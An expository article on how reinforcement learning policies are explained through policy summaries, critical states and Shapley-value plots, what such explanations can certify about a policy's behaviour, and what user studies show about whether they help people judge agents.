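# What summaries and local explanations of a reinforcement learning policy can certify

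## What is being explained, and what would it mean to certify it?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, from numerical rewards, how to act in a sequence of situations. It learns a policy, which is a rule that maps each situation to an action. In many current systems a neural network computes that rule, and people can't read it from the network's weights. Researchers therefore explain policies partially, with a few video clips of the program at work, a plot of which inputs mattered most, or an account of one particular decision. People then use these explanations to draw conclusions about how the policy behaves in general, and sometimes about whether it is safe. How well the explanations justify a conclusion depends on how strong the conclusion is and which situations it covers.

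### A car that learns to steer

Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Drive in a Day*, taught a small electric car to follow a lane on a 250-metre stretch of private road. The state, which is the information the program has at a given moment, consists of an image from one forward-facing camera and the car's speed and steering angle. The action is a steering angle and a target speed. The reward is forward speed, and a run ends when the safety driver takes over, so the car collects more reward the further it gets without help. The policy is the network that turns the state into an action. This policy always gives the same action for the same state, but other policies output a probability for each action, and the program draws one at random using those probabilities.

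A run of successive states and actions is a trajectory. In the notation of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, it begins S₀, A₀, R₁, S₁, A₁, R₂: a state, an action, the reward that follows, the next state. The learning program, which the field calls the agent, tries to maximise the return, a sum of all later rewards in which distant ones count for less:

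Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1, and Kendall and colleagues set it to 0.9. With a reward of 1 on every step, a run that goes on forever has a return of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, while a run that ends in a ditch after fifty steps has a return of 9.95. The ditch therefore barely lowers the return measured from the start of the run, which is the quantity that training maximises.

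A Q-value applies the same sum to a single choice. It is the return to expect from taking action a in state s and following the policy π from then on:

q_π(s, a) = E_π[Gₜ | Sₜ = s, Aₜ = a]

Suppose the car swerves left now and then drives as it usually does. On a wide empty road the policy can probably recover, so the Q-value of swerving is close to that of going straight. At the edge of the road the two Q-values are far apart. Many methods for summarising a policy use these gaps to decide which states to show. However, agents learn only estimates of Q-values, which can be wrong about the policy they describe. The car's estimates came from a second network.

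### Why nobody reads the whole policy

For a small enough problem, explanation and certification are both trivial. Sutton and Barto's textbook describes an office robot that collects empty soda cans and distinguishes only two states, high battery and low battery. In either state it can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one, and when the battery is low it can also recharge. One complete policy is to search when the battery is high and recharge when it is low. Under the textbook's rules for how the battery drains, a search can run it flat only if the search starts on a low charge. It follows, without any need to observe the robot, that under this policy the battery never runs flat in a run of any length.

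The car's policy can't be read this way. Even a toy camera with 10 × 10 pixels, each either black or white, has 2¹⁰⁰ possible images, about 10³⁰. With very many states, as *Finite Markov Decision Processes* notes, keeping a separate value for each becomes impractical, and the agent has to fit a function with fewer adjustable parameters than states, so there is no list to check. The network also doesn't store the behaviour for each state separately, since changing the parameters to improve the steering on one image will usually alter it on others.

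Most of those 10³⁰ images are visual noise that no road will ever produce, which suggests looking only at the visited states, the ones the policy reaches when it runs from its usual starting conditions. That helps a great deal, but the visited states are not a fixed set. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, stress that a policy's own actions shape the distribution of states it meets. If a car holds the middle of the lane, its camera records little except views from there, whereas if it drifts, the camera also records the verges. On the Kendall test road, the safety driver had to intervene every 22.7 metres on average for a dummy policy that drove straight ahead at constant speed, against every 143.2 metres for a network trained on raw camera pixels, and the camera will have recorded quite different images under the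 two policies.

Because of this loop, small errors can compound. A slight drift produces a slightly unfamiliar view, which makes the next command a little worse, and the drift grows. Marzari and colleagues point out that a policy can be robust at every step and still break a safety requirement over a long run. A record of visited states can also become outdated. If the network is retrained or the car starts somewhere else, the record may include states the car no longer encounters and omit ones it now does. Kendall and colleagues dealt with a related problem during training by adding random noise to the car's commands, partly so that the training data would include states outside the narrow range that a good driver reaches.

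### One decision or the whole policy

Researchers classify explanations by scope. A local explanation covers one decision, or at most the decisions in a region around one input. A global explanation is meant to describe the policy's general behaviour.

Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested a policy summary and a local explanation. Their agents drove on a simulated highway and earned reward from three sources: changing lanes, speeding up and keeping to the right-most lane. Each agent's network computed a separate Q-value for each source. The local explanation was a bar chart for a single traffic situation. It showed how much of each reward the agent expected from each of its five possible actions, so a viewer could see, for example, that the lane-changing reward dominated. Septon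 and colleagues state that local explanations give no information about behaviour in other contexts.

Septon and colleagues used a policy summary as their global explanation, a small set of states or trajectories picked to convey how the policy behaves overall. Formally, it consists of k trajectories, each a stretch of l consecutive states with the actions taken in them. They keep k small because people cannot review an agent's behaviour in all possible states. To build the highway summaries, they recorded 2,000 simulated drives per agent. A full training episode lasted 80 steps, so if the recorded drives were as long, the few moments shown to the viewer were chosen from up to 160,000.

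"Global" is the standard label for summaries, though it is an odd word for a method that shows only a few trajectories. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) counts methods that output a few important trajectories as global. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also lists summaries as global, along with surrogates, which are simpler models, such as decision trees, that imitate the policy. A surrogate gives an answer for every state, though it may not match the policy's, while a summary gives no information outside its k trajectories. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, a review of more than 250 papers, Saulières (2026) classes as policy-level explanations both summaries and plots made with SHAP, a technique that scores how much each input feature contributed to an output. Yet researchers who make those plots compute the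 scores one state at a time, over the states of one or more recorded episodes. A method gets the label because its subject is the policy as a whole, regardless of how many states anyone has looked at.

This is a defensible way to sort methods by purpose, but it invites a misreading, and the risk is greater when the summary is in words. In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) had a language model write policy summaries from logs of 50 episodes per agent. According to one summary, an agent "consistently demonstrates the ability to avoid obstacles". This reads like a general law about the policy, but it is based on 50 episodes. The claim is probably fair, because the same agent succeeded in all 500 episodes when Admoni and colleagues measured its performance, but someone who read only the summary would not know about that evidence. For summaries made of video clips, Admoni and colleagues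 cite experiments in which people's interpretation of a policy depended heavily on which examples they saw.

### What a certificate contains

Certifying a policy means showing that a stated property holds over a stated set of states or runs, either with certainty or with a stated confidence. A certificate therefore specifies a property, a domain and a strength.

In an example from Marzari and colleagues, a robot steers by laser range readings and can go forward, left or right. Its network gives these actions the scores y₀, y₁ and y₂, and the robot takes the action with the highest score. An obstacle stands directly ahead. The property is that the robot does not choose "forward", which means max(y₁, y₂) > y₀. The domain is a small box of sensor readings around the exact reading for that obstacle, to allow for sensor noise. The strength depends on the method used. A formal method that accounts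 for every point in the box can give certainty, while a probabilistic method bounds how likely an unsafe choice is within it.

That certificate covers one step, and checking it requires only the network. It does not establish that the robot avoids a collision, because a left turn may lead into a wall. People usually care about a property of whole runs, namely that from every starting state s₀ in a set X₀, the robot is not in a collision state at any later time t.

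∀ s₀ ∈ X₀, ∀ t ≥ 0: sₜ ∉ S_unsafe

Checking this requires a model of how the robot and its surroundings move, and the certificate is only as reliable as that model. The sentence "the robot avoids the obstacle" could describe either version, so there is good reason to distrust it until someone specifies the domain.

The reward also cannot substitute for the property being certified. Kendall and colleagues acknowledge that a car rewarded for distance travelled without an infraction might learn to avoid difficult manoeuvres, such as right turns in Britain. Such a car could earn a high return without ever reaching an address on the right-hand side of the road.

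### Three kinds of claim

Claims about a policy's behaviour come in three strengths, and a single example bears on each of them differently.

| Claim | What it asserts | One run that fits the claim | One run that goes against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrence: "it sometimes does X" | At least one run in the domain contains X | Proves it | Settles nothing |
| Rate: "it fails in fewer than one run in N" | A run drawn from a stated distribution fails with probability below 1/N | Settles nothing | Counts against it, without refuting it |
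| Never: "it never fails" | No run in the domain contains a failure | Settles nothing | Refutes it |

A single failed run, or a single state in which the claimed property fails, is a counterexample. It proves that the policy sometimes fails and disproves the claim that it never fails. Successful runs prove that the policy never fails only if they cover the whole domain. For example, a deterministic policy in a deterministic simulator with a single starting state has only one possible run, so one success is enough. Runs on a real road differ because the light changes, and the camera images change with it.

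After 11 training episodes, the best version of the car's policy drove the 250 metres without the safety driver taking over. This proves the occurrence claim that the policy can drive this road. The version trained on raw pixels needed the driver once, which refutes the claim that it never needs the driver. Neither result supports a claim about the rate of interventions, especially because Kendall and colleagues reported each model's best performance.

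A single failure can't strictly disprove a claim that a policy rarely fails, because even a policy that fails once in a million runs may happen to fail on the first run anyone watches. If the observer drew that run at random, the failure is still strong evidence against a claimed rate of "fewer than one in a million". But if the observer was searching for failures, finding one reveals almost nothing about how common they are. The failure rate also depends on the distribution of runs. A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab defines the probability of failure relative to a model of which disturbances are likely, which experts write down or a program learns from real-world data. Changing that model changes the rate, even if the policy stays the same.

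Engineers who test autonomous systems already treat finding failures, estimating their probability, and ruling them out as separate tasks. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes falsification, the search for disturbances that make a system fail, from estimating the probability of failure. Finding a failure proves that the system can fail, but a search that finds none doesn't rule failure out unless it was exhaustive. The textbook *Algorithms for Validation* (Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues) classes both tasks under sampling and treats reachability analysis, which bounds the states a system can reach, as a formal method. Of these methods, only reachability analysis can support a claim that something never happens across a large domain.

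A counterexample refutes only a claim whose domain contains it. Suppose a verifier finds a laser reading inside the box at which the robot would choose "forward". This disproves the claim about the box, but the claim about whole runs may still be true, because the robot might never reach that reading from any permitted start. For policies with an internal memory, Marzari and colleagues warn that approximate methods can produce spurious counterexamples, built on histories that could not happen. If a policy outputs probabilities, one recorded swerve shows only that swerving is possible in that state. The policy might swerve there nearly every time or once in a thousand.

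Each clip in a policy summary is recorded behaviour, so it proves that the policy behaved that way at least once, in the simulator or on the road where the clip was recorded. But the clips were chosen by a selection rule, usually because something about them stood out, rather than sampled at random, so the share of failures among them is not an estimate of how often the policy fails.

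## How are the cases in a policy summary chosen?

The simplest way to summarise a policy is to record the agent from the start and stop when the viewer runs out of time. Another is to draw clips at random from many recorded runs. *HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) used both methods as baselines. Both waste much of the viewer's attention because agents often do little of interest, and the paper gives the example of a self-driving car stuck in traffic for an hour. Unlike deliberately chosen clips, random clips give an unbiased estimate of how often stretches of that length contain a failure, though the estimate is very rough with only five clips.

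Saulières lists 29 works on policy summaries published up to 2024. Thirteen show sequences of states and actions, eight show critical states, six plot the influence of input features, and two compare policies. The works differ mainly in how they score a state, and each scoring method suits a different question about the policy.

### Clips around costly choices

Amir and Amir call a state important if a wrong action there would lose a lot of future reward. Their importance score is the gap between the agent's highest and lowest Q-value:

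I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

The HIGHLIGHTS algorithm runs the agent in a simulator and keeps a shortlist of at most k states. At each step it does the following:

1. It computes the importance score of the current state.
2. If the shortlist has room, or the score beats the lowest one on it, the state goes in. If the list was full, the lowest-scoring state drops out.
3. It saves a clip of the states around the new entry, so that the viewer sees the run-up and what happened next.
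4. It then skips about 50 states before considering another, so that clips don't overlap.

Amir and Amir ran 50 simulated games of Ms. Pac-Man and kept five clips of 40 states each. Each clip contains an important state, the 29 states before it and the 10 after it. States get high importance scores when a ghost is very close, or when Pac-Man has a chance to eat a ghost or one of the pellets that make ghosts edible.

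The result is close to the five highest-scoring states, but it can leave some of them out. Suppose a state with a score of 6 enters the list and a state with a score of 9 follows twenty steps later. The algorithm is still in its waiting period, so it never considers the second state, and the first state's clip ends before reaching it.

A HIGHLIGHTS summary is for someone who wants to know what the agent does when it estimates that a wrong move would do it the most harm. Amir and Amir warn that a poor agent may not recognise the states people would consider important, and suggest combining the estimates of several agents.

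The five most important states may also be nearly identical, such as five narrow escapes from a ghost. Amir and Amir's variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares each new state only with the most similar one already on the list. Suppose the list holds two ghost encounters with scores of 9 and 8 and a power pellet with a score of 3, and a new ghost encounter scores 8.5. Plain HIGHLIGHTS would drop the pellet. If the new encounter most resembles the one that scored 8, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV replaces that one and keeps the pellet. This method requires someone to define similarity, for instance as the distance between lists of feature values.

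### Critical states

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, wanted to show people which states a policy treats as critical, so that they could decide whether to use it and when to take over from it. They give two definitions. One uses the entropy H of the policy's action probabilities, which is zero if the policy always takes the same action and highest if all actions are equally likely. A state is critical if

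H(π(·|s)) < t

where t is a threshold that the researcher sets. The other definition compares the best action with the average over all |A| actions, which is what the agent could expect from choosing at random:

maxₐ Q(s, a) − (1/|A|) Σₐ Q(s, a) > t

The entropy definition can fail for a policy trained only to maximise return, because such a policy may become almost deterministic, and then every state has low entropy and counts as critical. Huang and colleagues therefore trained with Soft Actor-Critic, which adds an entropy bonus to the reward, so the policy learns to act randomly except where the choice of action matters. Even so, they found the Q-value definition more reliable, because a policy can earn the entropy bonus through quirks of the simulator. For example, if the simulator caps steering commands at a limit, a policy can vary its commands beyond that limit without changing what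 the car does.

For a simulated highway car, Huang and colleagues recorded 10,000 timesteps, kept the most critical 10%, and sorted those 1,000 states into ten clusters. They showed viewers the most critical state from each cluster, ten of the 10,000 recorded. The clustering prevents repetition, like the similarity check in HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, but it measures similarity by the activity of the network's last hidden layer. If two situations that a driver would treat differently produce similar activity in that layer, they may end up in the same cluster, and the viewer sees at most one of them.

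Taking the top 10% also changes what "critical" means. It always returns 1,000 states, even for a car that has driven only on empty road, whereas a fixed threshold could return none.

From these states, a viewer learns where the policy treats its choice as important, and can object to which states are listed as well as to the actions. If the list for a self-driving car includes no red lights, something may be wrong even if every action shown is correct.

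None of these scores directly measures danger. Huang and colleagues note that their simulated car often faced unavoidable crashes because it could only steer and was faster than the traffic around it. When every action leads to a crash, the Q-values should all be about equally low, with a gap close to zero, so the state isn't critical under the Q-value definition. The gap may have been large a moment earlier, when steering could still have prevented the crash.

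### Different formulas rank the same states differently

Suppose an agent has four actions with Q-values of 10, 9, 2 and 1. The largest minus the smallest is 9, and the largest minus the average of 5.5 is 4.5. *I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2022) used another version of the score, which Huber, Weitz and colleagues had proposed in 2020. It subtracts the second-largest Q-value from the largest, which gives 1 here.

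The table adds two more states for comparison. Its last column is based on the assumption that the policy picks each action with probability proportional to e raised to that action's Q-value.

| State | Q-values | Largest − smallest | Best − average | Best − second-best | Entropy (low = critical) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 9, 2, 1 | 9 | 4.5 | 1 | 0.59 |
| B | 10, 4, 4, 4 | 6 | 4.5 | 6 | 0.05 |
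| C | 10, 10, 10, 0 | 10 | 2.5 | 0 | 1.10 |

State C might be a wide road with a ditch on one side, where three actions are equally good and one is terrible. State B might be a narrow gap in traffic that only one action gets through. Ranking the states by largest action value minus smallest puts C first and B last. Best minus second-best and entropy both reverse this order, while best minus average ties A and B. If the summary had room for only one clip, the same recording of the same agent would yield the ditch under largest minus smallest and the gap in traffic under best minus second-best.

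None of these formulas is the correct one, because each measures the loss from a different mistake. Largest minus smallest is the loss from taking the worst action, best minus average is the average loss from taking a random one, and best minus second-best is the smallest loss from taking any action other than the best. The worst action can be a poor guide, though. If state A had a fifth action with a Q-value of −90, its largest-minus-smallest score would jump from 9 to 100, although no sensible agent would take that action. Amir and Amir acknowledge this problem for tasks with many possible actions.

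### Examples from which a reader could rebuild the policy

Someone who has watched a few clips will guess what the agent does elsewhere. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, choose examples to make that guess as accurate as possible. They look for the set T of k state-action pairs that maximises

ρ(π̂(T, M), π*)

where π* is the agent's policy, M is a model of how the reader generalises, π̂(T, M) is the policy that this model infers from the examples, and ρ measures how similar the two policies are.

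They tried two models of the reader. One is an imitation learner, which predicts that the agent will do in a new state what it did in similar ones. For this reader, the program adds examples one at a time, picking the one that leaves the fewest wrong predictions about the states not shown.

The alternative is a reader who works out what the agent is after and then how the agent would get it, which is known as inverse reinforcement learning. Each example then rules out some possible rewards. If an agent takes action a in state s when it could have taken a′, the reader can infer that

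w · (μ(s, a) − μ(s, a′)) ≥ 0

Lage and colleagues used a grid of coloured tiles as one of their tests. μ is the expected number of visits to each colour after an action, with later visits counting for less, and w is the worth of each colour. In the simplest case, if the agent steps onto a blue tile when it could have stepped onto a red one, blue must be worth at least as much as red. Repeating that example rules out no further values of w, so the program searches for a small set of examples that together rule out as much as the whole policy would.

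A summary built for one kind of reader can be useless to the other. For one pair of grid summaries, an inverse reinforcement learner correctly predicted 91% of the actions outside the summary built for it, but only 20% from the summary built for an imitation learner, which is no better than random guessing. Lage and colleagues picked this pair because it showed the effect, but averages over 75 runs in each of three test environments mostly showed it too. Summaries for people are harder to build because nobody knows in advance which model fits the reader, and Lage and colleagues found people using both strategies.

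This approach is suited to finding examples that would let a given reader predict the rest. Unlike importance scores, it has a built-in measure of success. However, the imitation version counts every unseen state equally. If dangerous states are few, a summary can omit them all and still score well, even if the reader wrongly predicts what the policy does in them.

Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2025), in *ToM4AI 2025*, a workshop volume, published a method by Choudhury, Miura and Zilberstein that also takes account of what the reader already believes. Their program represents the reader's beliefs as a set of n possible rewards R₁, …, Rₙ, and scores an action by how much likelier it is under the true reward R* than the reader would expect:

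P(a | s, R*) / [(1/n) Σᵢ P(a | s, Rᵢ)]

Suppose the agent has a 90% chance of turning left under the true reward. Showing a left turn scores 4.5 (90/20) if the reader thinks the chance is 20%, and 1 (90/90) if the reader already thinks it is 90%. The program plans whole demonstrations to score highly, so they focus on what the reader gets wrong. Choudhury and colleagues have so far tested this on simulated readers and plan studies with people.

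### States where two policies disagree

Summaries made separately for two agents can hide the differences between them. Two good agents may rate the same states as important and take the same actions in them, so their HIGHLIGHTS clips look alike even if the policies differ in many other states. Amitai and Amir developed DISAGREEMENTS for people who must choose between two agents and want to know where the choice matters.

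One agent, the Leader, acts in the simulator. In every state, the program also computes what the other agent, the Disagreer, would do. When the two actions differ, the Disagreer takes control for a few steps while the program records the states it visits. The program then returns to the point of disagreement and the Leader continues. The Disagreer gets 5 steps in Frogger, a game about crossing a road and a river, and 10 on a simulated highway. After ten runs the agents swap roles, because the Leader's actions determine which states come up.

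This can produce far more disagreements than anyone could watch, so the program ranks them and keeps five. Amitai and Amir decided against ranking by the two agents' opinions at the moment of disagreement. Each agent may rate the other's action as a blunder, for instance when one would overtake on the left and the other on the right, and a few seconds later both cars are in the same place. Their score instead compares the states that the two agents reach:

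Im = |V(s_L) − V(s_D)|

Here s_L and s_D are the last states on the Leader's and the Disagreer's paths. V is the sum of the two agents' valuations of a state, each rescaled to the range 0 to 1.

If the agents value the Leader's last state at 0.9 and 0.8, and the Disagreer's at 0.3 and 0.2, the importance is 1.7 − 0.5 = 1.2. If instead each agent values its own last state at 0.9 and the other's at 0.3, both sums are 1.2 and the importance is zero. The score therefore favours cases in which one agent ends up in a state that both rate as bad. The ranking can miss a real difference in priorities, such as speed against distance from other cars, even though Amitai and Amir give that kind of difference as a reason for comparing agents. A mistake that both agents make can't appear as a disagreement.

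### Rare, uncertain and recurring behaviour

A summary can show a state for reasons other than a value gap. Sequeira and Gervasio (2019), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, log the states an agent visits, the actions it takes and the states that follow, then search the log for several kinds of situation.

| Element | How the program finds it | What a viewer can ask |
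|---|---|---|
| Frequent and infrequent situations | Number of visits | What does the agent usually do, and where does it have little experience? |
| Certain and uncertain executions | How evenly the agent's actions in a state are spread | Where is it predictable, and where might it need help or more training? |
| Maxima and minima | States valued at least as highly, or as low, as every state seen to follow them | What is it trying to reach, and how does it cope with bad situations? |
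| Sequences | A likely path from a minimum to a maximum | How does it get out of trouble? |

The program measures certainty by dividing the entropy of the agent's past actions in a state by the maximum possible entropy. If an agent visited a state 100 times and took each of four actions 25 times, the result is 1. If it took one action 97 times and the others once each, the result is about 0.12.

These elements depend on when the log was made. Sequeira and Gervasio let the user record during training, after it, or both. A log from training includes the agent's early trial and error, so a state can count as uncertain even if the finished policy always takes the same action there. A clip of an infrequent state doesn't show whether the agent never explored it properly, learned to avoid it after dying there, or rarely saw it because the game seldom produces it.

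Written summaries, such as those of Admoni and colleagues, leave the selection to a language model. They aim to report what the agent tends to do across episodes, which a few clips can't show directly. But the reader has no importance score to recompute, and a pattern may be missing from the text either because it never occurred or because the model left it out.

### What a plot of feature influence averages away

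A summary plot of feature influence helps answer questions such as whether a car steers by the road markings or by the car in front.

To make the summary, a researcher first scores the influence of every feature in every recorded state. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, score influence with a method from game theory for dividing a payoff fairly among players. Here the players are the features, and the payoff is the probability of an action. If the agent learns the features' values one at a time, each new value may change that probability. A feature's Shapley value is the change it causes, averaged over every order in which the features could be learned.

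This requires an assumption about how the policy would act with some features unknown. Beechey and colleagues use its average behaviour over the states it visits that match the known features C:

π̃ₛ(C) = E[π(S, a) | S_C = s_C]

They illustrate why the assumption matters with a car that turns right at a junction, where a sign gives the direction and distance of its destination. Suppose the car follows the direction when it can see it and otherwise turns at random. Knowing the direction raises the probability of turning right from 0.5 to 1, so the direction gets a Shapley value of 0.5 and the distance gets 0. Now suppose either piece of information is enough to make the car turn right, and it turns at random only when it has neither. Whichever piece is added first raises the probability from 0.5 to 1 and the second adds nothing, so averaging over both orders gives each a value of 0.25. Both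 cars turn right when they can see the full sign, so nobody could tell which explanation applies by watching them at this junction.

The exact calculation is impractical with many features, because 20 features already have more than a million subsets, so researchers use approximations such as SHAP. They then plot the scores, often over time. Saulières reproduces a plot from a machine-control task in which each feature has a coloured curve that rises and falls during an episode.

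A ranking of features needs a single number for each. For the prediction error of ordinary machine-learning models, Beechey and colleagues explain, a feature's global Shapley value is the average of its values for individual inputs. For action probabilities, averaging over states can't rank the features, because every feature's average Shapley value is exactly zero. The average of π̃ₛ(C), as defined above, over the states the policy visits is the policy's overall probability of taking the action, whichever features C contains, so learning another feature never changes it.

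If a car always follows the signs, and half of them point right and half point left, the sign's direction contributes +0.5 to the probability of turning right where the sign points right and −0.5 where it points left. The average contribution is zero, although the direction completely determines which way the car turns.

Averaging the sizes of the influences and ignoring their signs restores the direction's value of 0.5. But this average no longer shows which way a feature pushes the policy, and it still favours common influences over rare ones. Suppose an obstacle sensor changes the probability of braking by 0.5 in one state out of a hundred and has no effect in the rest. Its average is 0.005. A feature that shifts the same probability by 0.01 in every state would rank twice as high, even if only the obstacle sensor prevents a collision. A plot with a separate dot for each state would show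 the outlier, if the recording includes a state with an obstacle.

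## Do people judge a policy better after seeing a summary?

People usually judge which of two agents is stronger more accurately after watching a well-chosen summary than after watching random clips. They are less good at noticing what a summary leaves out, and their confidence is a poor indicator of whether they are right.

The evidence comes from a few experiments. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, cite a survey in which only 16 of 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning included a user study. Researchers who recruit participants often ask them mainly whether an explanation was clear or satisfying. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that such ratings measure opinions and that researchers should test whether an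 explanation changes what people can do. Most of the experiments below gave participants tasks that researchers could score.

### Choosing the better agent

Amir and Amir trained three Ms. Pac-Man agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 episodes. The agents averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. Forty people then watched summaries of two agents at a time, with the scores hidden, and picked the one they would want to play on their behalf. Each correct pick earned them 10 cents. Everyone judged all three pairs of agents from HIGHLIGHTS clips, from random clips and from the first clips of a recording.

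The odds of a correct pick were 12.09 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS clips as with first clips, and 2.38 times as high as with random clips. If half the picks from the weaker method were correct, a ratio of 2.38 would mean about 70% correct with HIGHLIGHTS, and 12.09 would mean about 92%. The advantage over random clips was statistically significant only when people compared the 400-episode agent with the 2,000-episode agent. Amir and Amir's explanation is that the two weaker agents are hard to tell apart with any summary, while random clips are enough to tell the weakest from the strongest.

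First clips were especially misleading for that last pair, which should have been the easiest to judge. Viewers often called the strongest agent's play risky, and Amir and Amir suspect that it took more risks early in the game. First clips can therefore give a worse impression of an agent than its full record justifies.

In a second experiment, 48 people compared the same agents using HIGHLIGHTS, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV (which produces more varied summaries) and random clips. The odds of a correct pick were 3.06 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips, and 5.15 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV beat HIGHLIGHTS only for the two weaker agents, where the odds ratio was 4.2.

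When people explained their choice between those two agents, they often mentioned a clip in which a ghost ate the 200-episode agent. They had picked the right agent, but their reason was weak because the other agent may get caught just as often outside the clips people saw. Amir and Amir recognise that viewers can give single events too much or too little weight, and they recommend telling viewers how likely each situation is.

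*Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2020) repeated the comparison with neural-network agents and 134 people. One agent trained on the ordinary game score, another earned rewards only for eating power pills, and a third lost 100 points whenever a ghost ate it. After watching HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, people picked the higher-scoring agent in an average of 2.1 of 3 comparisons. With random clips, the average was 1.63, hardly better than the 1.5 expected from guessing.

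Written summaries may work about as well as clips for this purpose. Admoni and colleagues found that people preferred their language model's summaries to HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, and identified agents at least as well from the summaries as from the clips.

### When the clips mislead

Amir and Amir's three agents differed in skill because they had trained for different lengths of time. Amitai and Amir made the task harder by comparing agents that could all play Frogger reasonably well. Their expert averaged 110,000 points, an agent with a poorer view of oncoming cars averaged 55,000, and an agent with half the training averaged 50,000. Some of the 74 participants saw a separate HIGHLIGHTS summary for each agent, and the others saw DISAGREEMENTS clips, in which both agents start from the same situation and then diverge.

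People who saw a separate summary of each agent often failed to pick the better one, even though the expert scored about twice as much as either rival. Several thought the expert was indecisive, an impression Amitai and Amir trace to a single clip of the frog hopping back and forth between logs. People who saw the DISAGREEMENTS clips did significantly better on all three pairs of agents. Those clips showed what each agent would do in the same situation, so a difference between clips was more likely to reflect a difference between the policies.

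DISAGREEMENTS clips can mislead too. Amitai and Amir asked 45 people which of two highway agents gave higher priority to a trait such as speed or keeping its distance. One agent was rewarded for staying away from other cars, but by coincidence every clip in its HIGHLIGHTS summary showed it in the right-most lane. Viewers did badly on a question comparing it with an agent rewarded partly for driving in that lane, and DISAGREEMENTS produced significantly more correct answers on that pair. On another pair, DISAGREEMENTS seemed to do worse than HIGHLIGHTS, though the difference was not significant. In some of the DISAGREEMENTS clips, an agent that prioritized a clear road ahead happened to have an empty lane and drove faster than an agent trained for speed, which made it look as if it gave less priority to keeping its distance.

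In both cases the clips were accurate recordings, but viewers mistook a feature shared by a few clips for a feature of the policy. A longer summary might correct this, but viewers can't tell from the clips whether they need one.

### Missing states and wrong actions

Huang and colleagues used the paddle game Pong to test how people react when a set of critical states includes a wrong action or omits a state. They put the sets together themselves rather than taking the states from a trained policy, and divided 72 people among six groups. One group saw a correct set. Four others each saw a set with a single error: a missing critical state, a wrong action, a state that wasn't critical, or a state that was only weakly critical. The last group saw no states and learned only that the policy won 95% of the time.

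People who saw the wrong action trusted the policy significantly less than those who saw the correct set. They were also less willing to deploy it and more inclined to think it needed help. Leaving out a critical state had no significant effect on any of these ratings, even though the omission suggested that the policy would miss balls coming from above. Huang and colleagues think that because Pong is simple, people may have assumed the policy could handle the missing case. With only 72 people in six groups, the experiment may have been too small to detect a modest loss of trust from the missing state, though it did detect the loss from the wrong action.

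Participants also said whether they would take control of the paddle in six situations, two of which were critical. Nearly half of the people who had seen the policy act correctly in similar critical states still chose to take over. Those who had seen a set with a missing or unnecessary state tended to take over more often, but the evidence was weak (p = 0.11). So people may have noticed the flaw in the set without changing their overall opinion of the policy.

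Huang and colleagues' driving study used two real policies. Policy A trained for 10,000 iterations and crashed once every 700 timesteps on average, while policy B trained for 3,000 and crashed once every 640. These rates are close, but B failed in a few simple traffic situations that A could handle. Sixty people learned about both policies from critical states, from random states or from one minute of continuous driving. They rated how likely they would be to take control in nine situations, seven of them critical.

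People who had seen critical states reported being significantly more inclined to take the wheel from policy B than from policy A (p = 0.001). Neither of the other groups made this distinction. When asked directly how much they trusted each policy, the critical-states group rated A higher, but the difference was not statistically significant.

In the same experiment, however, people who had seen critical states were less likely than the other two groups to take control of either policy across the seven critical situations. The summary therefore reassured them about both policies, though to a lesser degree about the worse one. Policy B failed in at least two of those situations, so leaving it in control there would be a mistake. The main statistical test combines all seven situations, so it shows that people intervened more on the worse policy overall, but not that they intervened at the right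 moments.

### Explaining each decision as well

Explaining why the agent acted as it did might help viewers who misread clips. Huber and colleagues tried this with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most influenced the agent's decision. Half of their participants saw clips with the maps overlaid in green, and the other half saw the same kinds of clips without the maps.

Besides comparing agents, all participants chose up to three objects, such as ghosts or power pills, that they thought mattered most to each agent. They gained points for correct choices and lost points for wrong ones. Without the maps, people averaged 2.5 points from HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips and 1.5 from random clips. With the maps, the averages were 2.55 and 0.73. Scores were significantly higher with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips than with random clips, whether or not people saw the maps. Adding the maps did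 not significantly improve scores for either type of clip.

Most participants didn't mention the maps when they explained their answers. In pilot studies, an agent that had not yet learned what was important spread its attention over the screen, and some people thought it was good because they took this to mean that it was considering more information. The maps may have helped people describe an agent's strategy better. Among those who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, the average score for these descriptions was 1.50 without the maps and 2.13 with them, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.088).

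Septon and colleagues had more success with bar charts of the separate rewards that an agent expects. After excluding people who failed an attention check or finished too quickly, they had 127 participants for their highway agents and 159 for Pac-Man. Participants had to say which of two rewards an agent favored, or whether it favored neither. Those who saw the bars did significantly better in both games. HIGHLIGHTS clips helped more than clips of frequently visited states in Pac-Man but not in the highway game, and adding the HIGHLIGHTS selection to the bars did not significantly improve results overall.

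The participants with bar charts judged the agents' priorities better, even though they saw less of the agents' behaviour because they had still images instead of video. They did better partly because the charts came close to showing the answer, and Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the method may have suited the task too well.

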